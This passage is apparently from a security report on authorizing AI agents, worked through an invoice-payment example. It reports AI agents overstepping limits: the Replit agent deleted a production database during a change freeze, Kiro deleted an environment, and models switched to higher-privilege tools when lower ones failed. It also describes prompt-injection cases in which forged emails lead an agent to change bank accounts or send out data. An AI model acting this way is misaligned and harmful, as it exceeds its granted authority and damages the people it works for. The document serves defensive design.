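Several vendors sell identity systems for agents. South cites Microsoft Entra Agent ID and an Okta product as platforms that aim to let companies discover, approve and audit agents through procedures like those they use for employees. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine gives each agent its own principal and binds it to a trusted runtime environment, so that nobody can reuse a stolen credential elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud's service manages an agent's identity from prototype to deployment and protects the credentials the agent uses for outside services.

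These features make an agent easier to identify and its credentials harder to steal, but they do not by themselves establish whose authority the agent used. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, comes closer to doing so. Bengio and colleagues report that it supports delegation, and that an extension lets a company's identity provider control which tools an agent may access for a particular user. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, which lets a website verify that they came from the agent but not that a user approved them.

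South worries that each vendor will develop a proprietary system. Developers would then have to build a separate connection for each one, and companies would have to manage several security models with different weaknesses. The paper found little interoperability among these products in 2025.

### Objections to tying agents to people

Critics object that companies already struggle to manage their service accounts and would have even more identities to govern. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some systems create, copy and destroy short-lived agents so quickly that permanent credentials are impractical. The company can limit the growth by keeping one lasting directory entry for the invoice agent and identifying each run only inside its tokens, which expire on their own. South also points to experimental work on extending SCIM with a record type for agents that includes their owners and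 group memberships. Deleting that record should remove the agent from every connected service that supports the extension, but administrators would still have to delete its accounts by hand in the others.

Two-party tokens are also limited because some services accept only an API key and cannot read them. South proposes a gateway that records the person and the agent before swapping the token for the key, much like the proxy that Thakker recommends. An investigator would need to match the gateway's log with the service's own, and any call that bypassed the gateway would have no name attached.

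Naming people in tokens also reduces their privacy. South notes that the same records that help an auditor can let someone track a person's activity across many services. Jones and colleagues suggest including as little personal information as possible and, in some cases, using a pseudonym. The company could send the vendor of the supplier register a code instead of the clerk's name, and keep the list that links codes to names.

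The most important objection for unattended work is that the sponsor never sees the run. If the agent acts on a forged email at 02:14, while the head of accounts payable is asleep, a log with her name in it could make her look responsible for a decision she knew nothing about. Supporters can reply that managers already answer for work they do not watch, and that the sponsor sets the agent's limits and can withdraw the mandate she gave it. The log would also describe her role more accurately if it recorded the mandate's number instead of presenting her as the user.

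South offers Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) as a way to involve her in exceptional cases. This OpenID standard lets a program request approval on a person's own device and continue with other work in the meantime. If an invoice exceeded the €20,000 limit, the agent could send a request to her phone and process the other 399 invoices while it waited for her to wake up. But the company has to decide in advance which actions need her approval. A forged invoice for €19,500 from a registered supplier would meet every condition in her mandate, so the agent would not ask her to approve it.

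## The view that each action should be authorized separately

An agent's payment of a forged €19,500 invoice could pass every identity check described so far. The agent is genuine, its token names the right agent and mandate, and the amount is within the limit, but these checks don't establish that the payment is part of the job the company assigned. Supporters of per-action authorization therefore want a component outside the model to approve or reject each tool call just before it takes effect.

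Surapani and colleagues make the fullest case for authorizing each action separately. They describe authority as passing through five layers: the person whose request or role starts the work, the company that operates the agent, the main agent, any helper agents, and the services they call. In their view, each decision should take account of this chain, the operation and its target, the arguments (details of the call, such as an amount), the delegated scope, the timing, and the source of the content behind the call. The payment queue normally receives only the operation, the arguments and a credential.

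They also distinguish the path of authority from the path of information. A check that follows only authority would miss the influence of a stranger whose email the agent reads.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent correct suppliers' addresses and phone numbers. The register has only one permission for editing a supplier's record, and it also covers the bank account. If the model follows a forged email requesting a change to a supplier's account number, the register verifies the agent's certificate, confirms that the agent may edit supplier records, and makes the change.

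Authentication and authorization both worked as designed. The sender had no access to the register but got the agent to use its own access. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using authority that someone else gave it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a case of it. The possible damage depends on how much authority the agent holds at that moment, not on how clever the email is.

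In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize invoices, which requires only read access. The agent finds a payment request in one message and passes it to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call.

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, which lowers the failure rate, according to the review. But an attacker can keep trying. If a model obeyed 2% of forged instructions and each attempt were independent, fifty emails would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success.

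Narrower permissions on the register would fix this case, but the agent would still need permission to post payment proposals, and an attacker could use a hostile email to try to misuse that permission too.

### One call through a gateway

A policy enforcement point is the component that lets a request through or blocks it according to policy. The company could build one into a gateway that sits between the agent and its services. A call would then go through these steps:

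1. **Proposal.** The model asks to post a payment proposal. The agent's software sends the request to the gateway and authenticates with the agent's own certificate. It has no credential for the payment queue.
2. **Collecting the facts.** The gateway takes the agent's identity from the certificate, the task and sponsor from the mandate, and the run from the scheduler. It reads the arguments in the request. Earlier tool results also came through the gateway, so it can look up which of them contained text from outside the company.
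3. **Decision.** The gateway sends these facts to a policy decision point, a program that evaluates the company's rules and returns an answer.
4. **Credential.** If the answer is yes, the gateway obtains a short-lived token for the payment queue, attaches it to the request and forwards it. Neither the model nor the agent's software ever receives the token.
5. **Result.** The gateway records the decision and returns the queue's reply, or a refusal, to the agent.

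Here are two calls from the same run:

| | Call at 02:09 | Call at 02:14 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain of principals** | Head of accounts payable (mandate), invoice-agent, run-20261119-0200 | The same |
| **Task** | Match invoices and propose payments | The same |
| **Operation** | Create a payment proposal | Edit a supplier |
| **Arguments** | Supplier 1182, €430, order 7731 | Supplier 1182, new bank account |
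| **Source of the content** | Supplier's email; the amount matches the order database | Supplier's email only |
| **Decision** | Allow | Deny |

The gateway denies the second call because the nightly task does not include changing bank accounts, so the denial does not depend on anyone recognising the email as a forgery. A clerk can phone the supplier in the morning, using the number already on file.

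The same gateway would block the forged invoice for €19,500 if its rules required a matching purchase order. A forger who knew of a real order for that amount could get a proposal approved, but the money would go to the account in the register, which belongs to the real supplier.

This works only if the gateway gets its facts from somewhere other than the model. If the gateway relied on the model's output to confirm that an invoice matched order 7731, an email that caused the model to output a false match would also defeat the gateway's check. The gateway therefore has to look up the order itself.

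The source of the content is harder to use because, once the model has read its first email, any later request might reflect something an outsider wrote. Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorization before it writes anything. For the invoice agent, all 400 proposals would need that authorization, because each starts from an email. The company therefore needs rules that compare each proposal with records outsiders cannot edit. The review also describes CaMeL, a research system that works out the steps of a task from the user's trusted request. Text that arrives later can supply values for those steps but cannot add new ones. This would suit an invoice that follows the usual pattern better than one that requires unplanned steps.

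A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but a call that takes another route avoids it. A check inside the payment queue is harder to avoid, though the queue usually receives little information about the task. The review gives the example of a calendar assistant that reads a meeting invitation containing a request to email salary data to an outside address. A check at the email service would receive only a valid token and an external recipient, so it would have to block all external mail or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a company needs checks in several places. The invoice company could check the task at the gateway and also set the payment queue to refuse any approval from the agent's account.

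### Seven requirements and the gaps in current tools

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorizing agents:

1. The company can trace every call to a verified chain of principals.
2. Each delegation states the permitted operations, resources, recipients, time window and purpose in a form that software can check.
3. Authority never grows as one agent passes it to another.
4. The task limits what an agent may learn by combining calls that are each permitted.
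5. Authority ends when the task ends or somebody withdraws it, even if the token has time left.
6. A control outside the model can block or change any call before it takes effect.
7. Tamper-resistant records connect each action to a person.

The reviewers then compared these requirements with ten families of existing mechanisms, including OAuth, SPIFFE and sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment). These mechanisms cover identity, expiry and logging fairly well inside a single organisation, but that coverage fails between organisations. Several research systems can check calls before they run, but no standard ensures that every agent's calls pass through such a check. The widest gap concerns combined information, which no family covers more than partially.

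These ratings are judgements about the literature the reviewers examined, much of which had not been peer reviewed. Two reviewers scored the mechanisms independently, disagreed on nine of the seventy scores, and then settled their differences.

They also rated particular products from their specifications and documentation. They rated enforcement in Amazon's Bedrock Agents as substantial because every call passes through AWS's permission checks, but those checks receive no information about the human sponsor or the task. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lets an agent start with narrow access and request more when an operation needs it. However, the protocol does not stop authority from growing as one agent hands work to another.

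A company does not have to meet all seven requirements at once. The review prioritises identity, enforcement and logging for a single agent with fixed tools inside one organisation. The invoice agent fits that description as long as it works without helpers.

### Three ways to express a decision

A scope such as "proposals:create" allows a payment of any size to any supplier. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called `authorization_details` that can carry much more. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of permission to transfer €45 to one named merchant, which ordinary scopes cannot express well. For the call at 02:09, the gateway could request a token with these details:

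```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "payment_proposal",
      "actions": ["create"],
      "supplier": "1182",
      "order": "7731",
      "amount": {"value": "430.00", "currency": "EUR"}
    }
  ]
}
```

If the authorization server approves the request, the payment queue receives a token for this one proposal. The queue must be able to read the details and reject a request that differs from them. The queue, the gateway and the authorization server must also use the same definition of "payment_proposal". Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard gives software no way to discover what a given type requires, so organisations have to agree on it separately. His draft would let programs look this up and see what was missing when a request failed.

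AuthZEN standardises the conversation between the enforcement point and the program that makes the decision. For the call at 02:14, the gateway might send:

```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "agent", "id": "invoice-agent"},
  "action": {"name": "change_bank_account"},
  "resource": {"type": "supplier", "id": "1182"},
  "context": {
    "run": "run-20261119-0200",
    "task": "match-invoices",
    "content_source": "external-email"
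  }
}
```

The reply would be `{"decision": false}`. Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* explains that the reply can also carry other information, such as a demand for stronger authentication, and that the specification doesn't prescribe the form of the policy. A company could therefore replace its policy software without rebuilding its gateways. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records that members approved the interface in January by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. The interface accepts context, but the company still has to define "content_source" and make sure its value is true.

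Relationship-based policies decide access by following connections between people, agents and resources. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent may view the folder only if somebody with access has delegated to it and it has an active session in the engineering department. It loses access when the hour ends or when an administrator removes the session.

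Such a rule would stop a department head from using the invoice agent to see supplier details she is not allowed to see. In the nightly run, however, the same agent reads the emails and posts the proposals, so the relationships alone would not show that an email had misled it. Ibrahim and Li describe a safer arrangement for software development, in which one agent reads documents and another changes code. A hostile document can influence the first agent, but that agent has no permission to change the code. The invoice company could split its agent in the same way, though the agent that posts proposals would still need to check what the other agent passed to it.

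### Four hundred small payments

Checking calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many calls. Suppose the head of accounts payable lowers the limit in her mandate from €20,000 to €500 per proposal. The agent can still post 400 proposals of €500 in a night, for a total of €200,000, and each would pass the check on its amount.

A cumulative limit would stop this. If the average invoice is €120, a normal night comes to €48,000, so the company might set a limit of €60,000 per night across all runs. The gateway would keep a running total and allow a new proposal only if

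total already accepted tonight + new amount ≤ €60,000.

At €500 each, the first 120 proposals would reach the limit and the gateway would block the next one. The gateway has to check the total and add the new amount in a single step. Otherwise, two overlapping runs could each read a total of €59,800 and add €200, bringing the total to €60,200.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, simulated a similar control with an agent placing 1,000 purchase orders. The rules called for a slowdown once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. A policy system with no response to that threshold exceeded it about 937 times, while one that slowed spending did so about 99 times, a reduction of 89.5%. The second system still had some overages because it reacted only after an order had exceeded the threshold, whereas the formula above checks the total first. The result mainly compares having a spending control with not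 having one, and Besanson expects other software with the same control to perform about as well.

A nightly limit applies equally to forged and real invoices, so on an ordinary night an attacker could still add €12,000 before the total reached €60,000. A separate weekly limit for each supplier would make it harder to send that money to one account, but the company would have to raise a supplier's limit whenever that supplier delivered a large order.

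The combined-information gap that Surapani and colleagues identify is more difficult because information can't be tracked with a running total. The invoice agent may need to read what several suppliers charge for the same part. If it put one supplier's price in the payment reference for another, the second supplier would learn a competitor's price, even though each lookup and each proposal could be permissible by itself. A company can block combinations it has anticipated, but the review found no mechanism that limits everything an agent might infer to what its task requires.

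### Delay and the difficulty of writing policies

Per-action checks take time. Ibrahim and Li tested relationship-based checks on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest test, which had about 786,000 recorded relationships. Some slow checks raised the average more than the median, to as much as 2.2 times that of the same system without agents. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a fuller evaluation of the task and the source of the content could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds per call, the invoice agent's 1,200 calls would take four minutes longer. That delay would matter little for an overnight job, but more for an agent that makes hundreds of calls while a customer waits.

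Companies could save time by giving low-risk calls only a quick check, but the software that sorts the calls then becomes a target. According to the review, an attacker could also trigger so many borderline requests, each needing a full evaluation, that the system could not keep up.

A more serious objection is that a company cannot write a rule for each of an agent's steps if it cannot list those steps in advance. For the invoice agent, the company can avoid much of this problem by concentrating on calls that change something. The agent may search the mailbox and order database in many ways, but it has few reasons to write anything except a payment proposal. The company needs precise rules for those proposals and can leave the agent more freedom in how it searches.

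This is harder for an agent with an open-ended job, such as "fix whatever is slowing down the website". A language model could translate the request into a policy, but Surapani and colleagues point out that misleading text could also lead the model to write itself a broader policy. They suggest pre-approved templates for common tasks, which are easier to verify but less flexible. The nightly invoice job suits a template well because it barely changes.

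Strict policies also block legitimate work, such as paying a supplier that has changed banks or an invoice that exceeds the original order because freight costs rose. The review notes that studies almost always leave out how often a defence refuses legitimate requests. A gateway could stop every attack by refusing every request, so before relying on one, a company should use its own invoices to measure both how many attacks it stops and how many legitimate requests it refuses.

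### Approval fatigue

The usual way to handle a doubtful call is to ask a person. Surapani and colleagues would require renewed human approval for deletions, permission changes, messages to outsiders and all payments. The invoice company's finance staff already approve or reject every proposal in the morning. Reviewing 400 proposals at 30 seconds each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Thirty seconds leaves little time to investigate a proposal, and the total gives staff a strong reason to hurry.

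NIST compares the resulting fatigue to a known attack in which thieves send repeated sign-in prompts until the victim accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no figures for how often people wrongly approve agents' requests.

Asking a person only about exceptions may still create a lot of work. In Besanson's simulation, the system with all the controls referred about 160 of 1,000 orders to a person, mostly because it sent every first-time supplier for review. At the same rate, the invoice company would have 64 referrals a night, which would take more than six hours of staff time at the simulation's average of six minutes each. Besanson chose these rates, and a company with few new suppliers would have far fewer referrals.

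Better prompts could help staff use the time well. Surapani and colleagues would show the person the operation, its arguments, the limits of the agent's authority and the content that influenced the request. The person could then approve the operation once, narrow it or refuse it. A clerk who saw "change bank account, requested in an email from outside the company" would have a reason to phone the supplier, which she would not get from a prompt that only asked her to allow the invoice agent to continue.

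NIST also mentions "flight plans", which a person approves before the agent acts. The mandate works similarly for routine invoices. If an exception comes up at 02:14 in an unattended run, the gateway can deny the call and save it for review, so nobody has to decide at that hour.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway that can obtain credentials for the mailbox, order database, register, payment queue and model API is more valuable to an attacker than any one of those credentials. The gateway would also be a single point of failure. If it failed at 02:00, the company would have to let the agent work without checks or leave 400 invoices until morning, and waiting is the better choice for a job that proposes payments.

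Supporters can reply that the credentials have to be somewhere, and a small, closely monitored gateway is easier to protect than many agents that read emails from strangers. This is reasonable, but it depends on how the company builds the gateway. The gateway should request short-lived tokens as needed rather than store permanent keys. Each department could run its own gateway, so that an attacker who broke into the one for finance would not also gain control of payroll. The policies could be stored on a separate system with different administrators.

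The gateway must also be the only route to the services. If the agent can connect to the payment queue directly, it could use an old key from somebody's email to bypass every rule. The company can prevent this by blocking direct connections and disabling credentials issued outside the gateway. The gateway's tokens should name the agent so that the queue can log the agent's name.

Even with these precautions, an attacker who took over the gateway could ignore its policies and request any token the gateway was entitled to. The services therefore need their own limits. For example, if the payment queue never lets the gateway's credentials approve a payment, the attacker could fill the queue with false proposals but would still need somebody in finance to approve them.

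## How far permissions can be fixed before a run

A fixed permission is a limit that someone sets before the run and that holds whatever the model requests. For example, a payment queue might refuse every approval from the agent's account. Such limits follow the principle of least privilege. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts Saltzer and Schroeder's classic wording of it, that a program should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

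Fixing permissions before a run requires someone to know what the job needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that nobody knows this for a language model, which can act like any number of different programs, and that the person who gives it a task may know nothing about security. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A broad access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, for every repository its user can reach. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safe, but it would block the user's next request, to fix a failing build.

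Supporters of ordinary service accounts would fix the permissions by the account's purpose and let any other action fail. Those who want credentials to name a person would also limit the agent to what that person may do, and Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends checking both sets of permissions. Checking the person's permissions helps when a department head makes a request, but it helps less in the nightly run, because the sponsor may herself be allowed to approve payments. Supporters of per-action authorization treat fixed permissions as an outer boundary and decide whether to allow each call within it.

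Okta also proposes granting access when a task starts and withdrawing it when the task ends, though it says this may require changes to the systems involved. The invoice agent would need much the same permissions every night, so the main benefit is that it would not have them during the day. Its needs are also easier to list than the coding assistant's, because its job stays the same.

### Setting the permissions

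A company can set an agent's standing permissions in seven steps:

1. List the tools that the task needs, then the operations within each tool. "Mailbox" is too coarse, because searching, reading, sending and deleting are separate operations.
2. Separate reading from writing. AWS already sorts every action on its platform into List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Deletion needs its own line, since few jobs require it.
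3. Separate test from production, with different accounts and credentials for each. The same applies between production systems. At Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that AI agents attacked in July 2026, several clusters shared one connector credential.
4. Restrict each operation by resource, time and network. The invoice agent needs one mailbox, between 02:00 and 06:00, from a machine that can connect only to the five services. A daytime rerun would need a separate grant.
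5. Set a ceiling that later grants cannot exceed.
6. Run the workflow on trial and remove the rights it does not need.
7. Cap the number of calls and the amount the agent can spend.

Here is the result for the invoice agent. The first draft is what a developer in a hurry might grant.

| Tool | First draft | Worst single action | Reduced | Worst single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mailbox** | Read, send and delete in all finance mailboxes | Email a confidential contract to a stranger | Read the invoice mailbox | Read a message that contains a password |
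| **Order database** | Read and write every table | Delete all purchase orders | Read orders, up to 50 rows per query | Read 50 rows of suppliers' prices |
| **Supplier register** | Read and edit every field | Replace a supplier's bank account | Read one supplier's name, address and bank account at a time | Read a supplier's bank details |
| **Payment queue** | Create, edit and approve proposals | Approve a false payment of any size | Create proposals of up to €20,000 for registered suppliers | Propose a false payment of €20,000 |
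| **Model API** | The company's shared key, with no spending limit | Submit a batch job that uses up every team's budget | Its own key, one model, €30 a night | Use up the night's budget on one long request |

As with rules for single calls, the tightest limits apply to writing, and the reading permissions stay fairly broad. The company could narrow some of the reading permissions by changing the tools. If the agent reads bank details only to compare them with those on an invoice, the register could offer an operation that takes the invoice's account number and returns yes or no depending on whether it matches.

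### A ceiling on later grants

Permissions tend to accumulate because engineers add rights to fix failed runs and nobody removes them afterwards. A cap on each role's permissions limits the damage, provided that a different team controls the cap. AWS calls its version a permissions boundary. The boundary grants nothing itself, and a role can normally use only the permissions that both its own policy and the boundary allow. If the security team leaves deletion out of the boundary, an engineer can't enable it by adding it to the agent's role.

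A ceiling can also forbid combinations of capabilities. Parkinson and colleagues use a rule that Meta published in 2025, under which an agent should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send information out within one session. The invoice agent reads strangers' emails, looks up bank details and posts to the payment queue, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid its nightly job.

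Withdrawing a permission halfway through the run would not help, because what the model has already read can still influence it. In this design, the session counts as having had sensitive data until the company discards the model's context. Parkinson and colleagues would require the owner to approve each exception, or a trusted process to pass cleaned data to a separate session. The company could fairly reply that a proposal changes nothing until a person approves it, but its safety would then depend on how carefully finance staff read 400 proposals.

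Within the ceiling, Parkinson and colleagues would give the agent a small permanent baseline of permissions and let it request more for a limited time, inside an envelope that its owner has approved beforehand. This suits a job that runs at 02:00 because software can grant any permission inside the envelope without waiting for a person to approve it. If an invoice refers to a three-year-old order, the agent could get read access to the archive for an hour.

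Borrowing uses up a budget, and the charge for each minute is

power × closeness to the ceiling × repeated requests.

In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The closeness multiplier is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. A session with one of Meta's three properties has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The software refuses requests for the third. Repeated requests raise the price for a while, so a hijacked agent that asks for one repository after another soon runs out of budget. Loans also get shorter as power rises, lasting at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

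The budget firmly limits extra access. If it starts at 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, the agent can use at most 900 units in an hour without a top-up from the owner. That is enough for fifteen read permissions for the whole hour at the lowest possible rate. Like a gateway, the budget works only if the agent has no other route to the services.

The model also sees the prices, which should encourage it to ask for less. In the worked example, a coding agent reads the code first, requests write access once it has found the fault, and returns both permissions when it finishes. It spends 93 units and has write access for six minutes. Requesting both read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units. These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and whether real models would respond to the prices remains an open question.

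### Caps on calls and spending

Caps limit a run that goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw. The invoice agent normally makes 1,200 calls a night. If it got stuck and repeated one lookup every second until its access ended at 06:00, it would make 14,400 calls. A cap of 1,800 calls would stop it after half an hour.

But 800 invoices might arrive at the end of a month and need 2,400 legitimate calls. A cap on calls per invoice adapts better to changes in volume. If the company allows 12 calls per invoice, four times the usual number, a loop that makes one lookup per second ends after 12 seconds and the agent moves on. Outsiders decide how many emails arrive, so the company still needs a nightly cap. It could set this at 3,600 calls, one and a half times the number made on the busiest night.

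Model use needs a separate spending cap, because a request that includes a year of correspondence costs far more than a short one. If a normal night costs €20, the €30 limit in the table leaves some room. The company should set this limit with the model provider or in a proxy, since a model may not follow a limit that appears only in its instructions. Neither cap limits how much the agent proposes to pay, so the running total described earlier is also needed.

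When a run reaches a nightly cap, the agent should stop, keep the proposals it has finished and alert its technical owner. An attacker could flood the mailbox to make the agent stop. The company would then pay some suppliers late, which is much less serious than paying a thief.

### Rights that past logs miss

To find unused permissions, a company can run the workflow for several weeks, see which permissions appear in the logs and remove the others. This method is quick, but it can remove permissions that rare tasks need. A 90-day trial has about a 75% chance of missing a task that comes up once a year on a random date, and a 32% chance of missing one that comes up on four random dates a year.

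Year-end work follows the calendar, so a trial from September to November is certain to miss it. In January, the agent may have to match late December invoices to orders from a year the accountants have closed, or process suppliers' credit notes for annual rebates. If the company removed access to closed orders in December, the agent would be unable to match those invoices a few weeks later.

Permissions derived from logs can also be too broad. *VEPA* (2026) notes that researchers who derive access rules from logs worry that sparse evidence will lead to overly permissive rules. For example, a workflow that read the archive on a single night could be given permanent read access to it.

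A log shows what the agent did, which may be more than it needed to do. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of excessive access, found that a request about several items leads models to use a tool that covers many resources, when they could have used a narrower tool several times. If the invoice agent exported the whole supplier register to look up thirty names, the export would look necessary from the log.

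A company should therefore ask the accounts staff about each unused right before removing it. It can also replay last January's invoices in the test system. Rights used only for year-end work can go into a separate role that the sponsor switches on from 2 to 20 January. Parkinson and colleagues likewise let the owner decide what to remove or add, arguing that frequent use of a permission shows that the agent needs it, not that permanent access is safe.

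### How common excess access is

Software had too much access before companies used AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's 2023 analysis which found that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions.

The most detailed survey on agents comes from 1Password, which sells credential management tools. The company questioned 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents reached data they weren't approved to access at about four in ten organisations, and 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities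 with too many privileges.

Those answers are the respondents' own estimates. The 33% covers every kind of non-human identity, so some of the incidents may have involved no agent. 1Password also had a product to sell. SiliconANGLE's *1Password aims to cut standing access risks for AI agents* (2026) reports that in late July the company launched a service that gives agents access for a single task. The survey is reasonable evidence that excess access is common, but weak evidence for the exact percentages.

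*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identities of applicants for consumer credit. The company had no procedure for fitting credentials to an agent's task, so the agents received production service accounts with far more access than any task required. Access reviews later found permissions that nobody could justify. This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it.

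Wu and colleagues examined 68,312 published "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. They confirmed that 6,590, nearly 10%, took actions that at least one task did not need or permit. One skill was supposed to chart a user's working hours from local records, but its instructions also included sending the report to an outside Telegram account. Sending a report may be excessive only when the user has not asked for it, so a permission list for the whole skill cannot determine whether to allow it.

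Models also use tools with more privilege than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six could complete it. Six models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks, while three did so in less than 10%.

This got worse when Yang and colleagues made the lower-privilege tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The study did not test refusals, but they might well have a similar effect. An agent with tight permissions should therefore get a clear reason when a service refuses its request, and its tool list should not contain a higher-privilege alternative.

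Training can reduce the tendency. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model completed tasks safely 34 percentage points more often than the original model did when given the same rules and prompt. The paper still recommends keeping such a model behind ordinary system controls.

### The Replit deletion and the Kiro outage

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent was still able to make them. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

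Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced, "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. In a later blog post, copied by PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that its applications had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. Step 2 or step 3 of the method above would probably have prevented the loss.

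In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. Amazon disputes much of what the press reported about the incident.

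Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless users configure it otherwise. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production.

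Both sides' accounts are consistent with an agent that used valid but overly broad permissions. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, according to a repost of the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

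In both cases, the damage came from a permission to delete that the agent probably did not need, and neither case involved an unattended scheduled run. They are good evidence for removing such permissions, but they cannot show how well an agent behaves after they are removed.

### Harm within a correct scope

Some experimental evidence supports restricting tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about which calls the agent may make. In benchmark tests, such rules cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agents remained useful. However, benchmarks contain a limited set of attacks, and a determined attacker can look for harmful calls that the rules allow.

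The invoice agent could still propose paying the forged €19,500 invoice or match a real invoice to the wrong order, and a tired clerk could approve either.

Information is harder to protect. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one server. An access rule can give the agent the key or withhold it, but it cannot ensure that the agent uses the key only for that upload. Tracking where the information goes would be better, but nobody can yet tell which of a model's inputs affected a given output. A cautious system therefore has to treat every input as having affected the output, and soon it treats every output as secret.

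Short-lived access does not solve this either. Parkinson and colleagues' budget limits how much access an agent has and for how long, but they point out that an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. They would forbid permissions whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use.

Permissions also cannot ensure that the agent does its work. A hostile email might cause the model to skip a competitor's invoices for a month. No service would log a denial, because the agent would not have requested access to those invoices.

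## Scheduled rotation or credentials that expire by themselves

A thief can use a stolen credential only within its permissions and only until it expires or is disabled. A company can limit that time by rotating stored secrets on a schedule, for example by replacing each key every 30 or 90 days and disabling the old one. Alternatively, it can stop storing secrets and issue tokens that expire automatically after minutes or hours.

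NIST prefers expiring credentials for agents. In its post on agent identity, it notes that many agents exist only briefly, but that not everyone who runs them realises their credentials should be just as short-lived. The invoice agent runs only between 02:00 and 06:00, but a 90-day key also works for the other 20 hours of each day, when any call using it is probably a mistake or an attack.

Expiring tokens cannot replace every stored key, because some services, such as the model API in this example, accept only a static key. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies and cloud providers, notes that systems unable to read tokens may need a proxy or translation service, which adds complexity and possible weaknesses. A proxy keeps the key away from the agent, but somebody still has to rotate it. For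 a database that accepts only passwords, the company can use a secrets vault, software that stores secrets and hands them to authorised programs. Some vaults can create a temporary database account for each run and delete it afterwards.

Token systems also have long-lived keys. An authorization server signs its tokens with a private key, and a thief who had that key could forge a token for any agent. So even a company with no static API keys has to rotate its signing keys.

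### How long a stolen key keeps working

Suppose a company rotates a key every T days and a thief copies it at a random moment. The next rotation is then equally likely to fall at any point in the following T days. The thief loses access at that rotation or when the company notices the theft and disables the key, D days after it was copied, whichever comes first.

If D is no longer than T, there is a D/T chance that the rotation comes first, and the thief then has access for D/2 days on average. Otherwise the thief has access for the full D days. The mean exposure is

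(D/T) × (D/2) + (1 − D/T) × D = D − D²/(2T).

If D is longer than T, the rotation always comes first and the mean is T/2.

| Lifetime of the credential | Theft detected after 1 day | Theft detected after 21 days | Theft never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90 days** | 23.9 hours | 18.6 days | 45 days |
| **30 days** | 23.6 hours | 13.7 days | 15 days |
| **7 days** | 22.3 hours | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
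| **1 hour** | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

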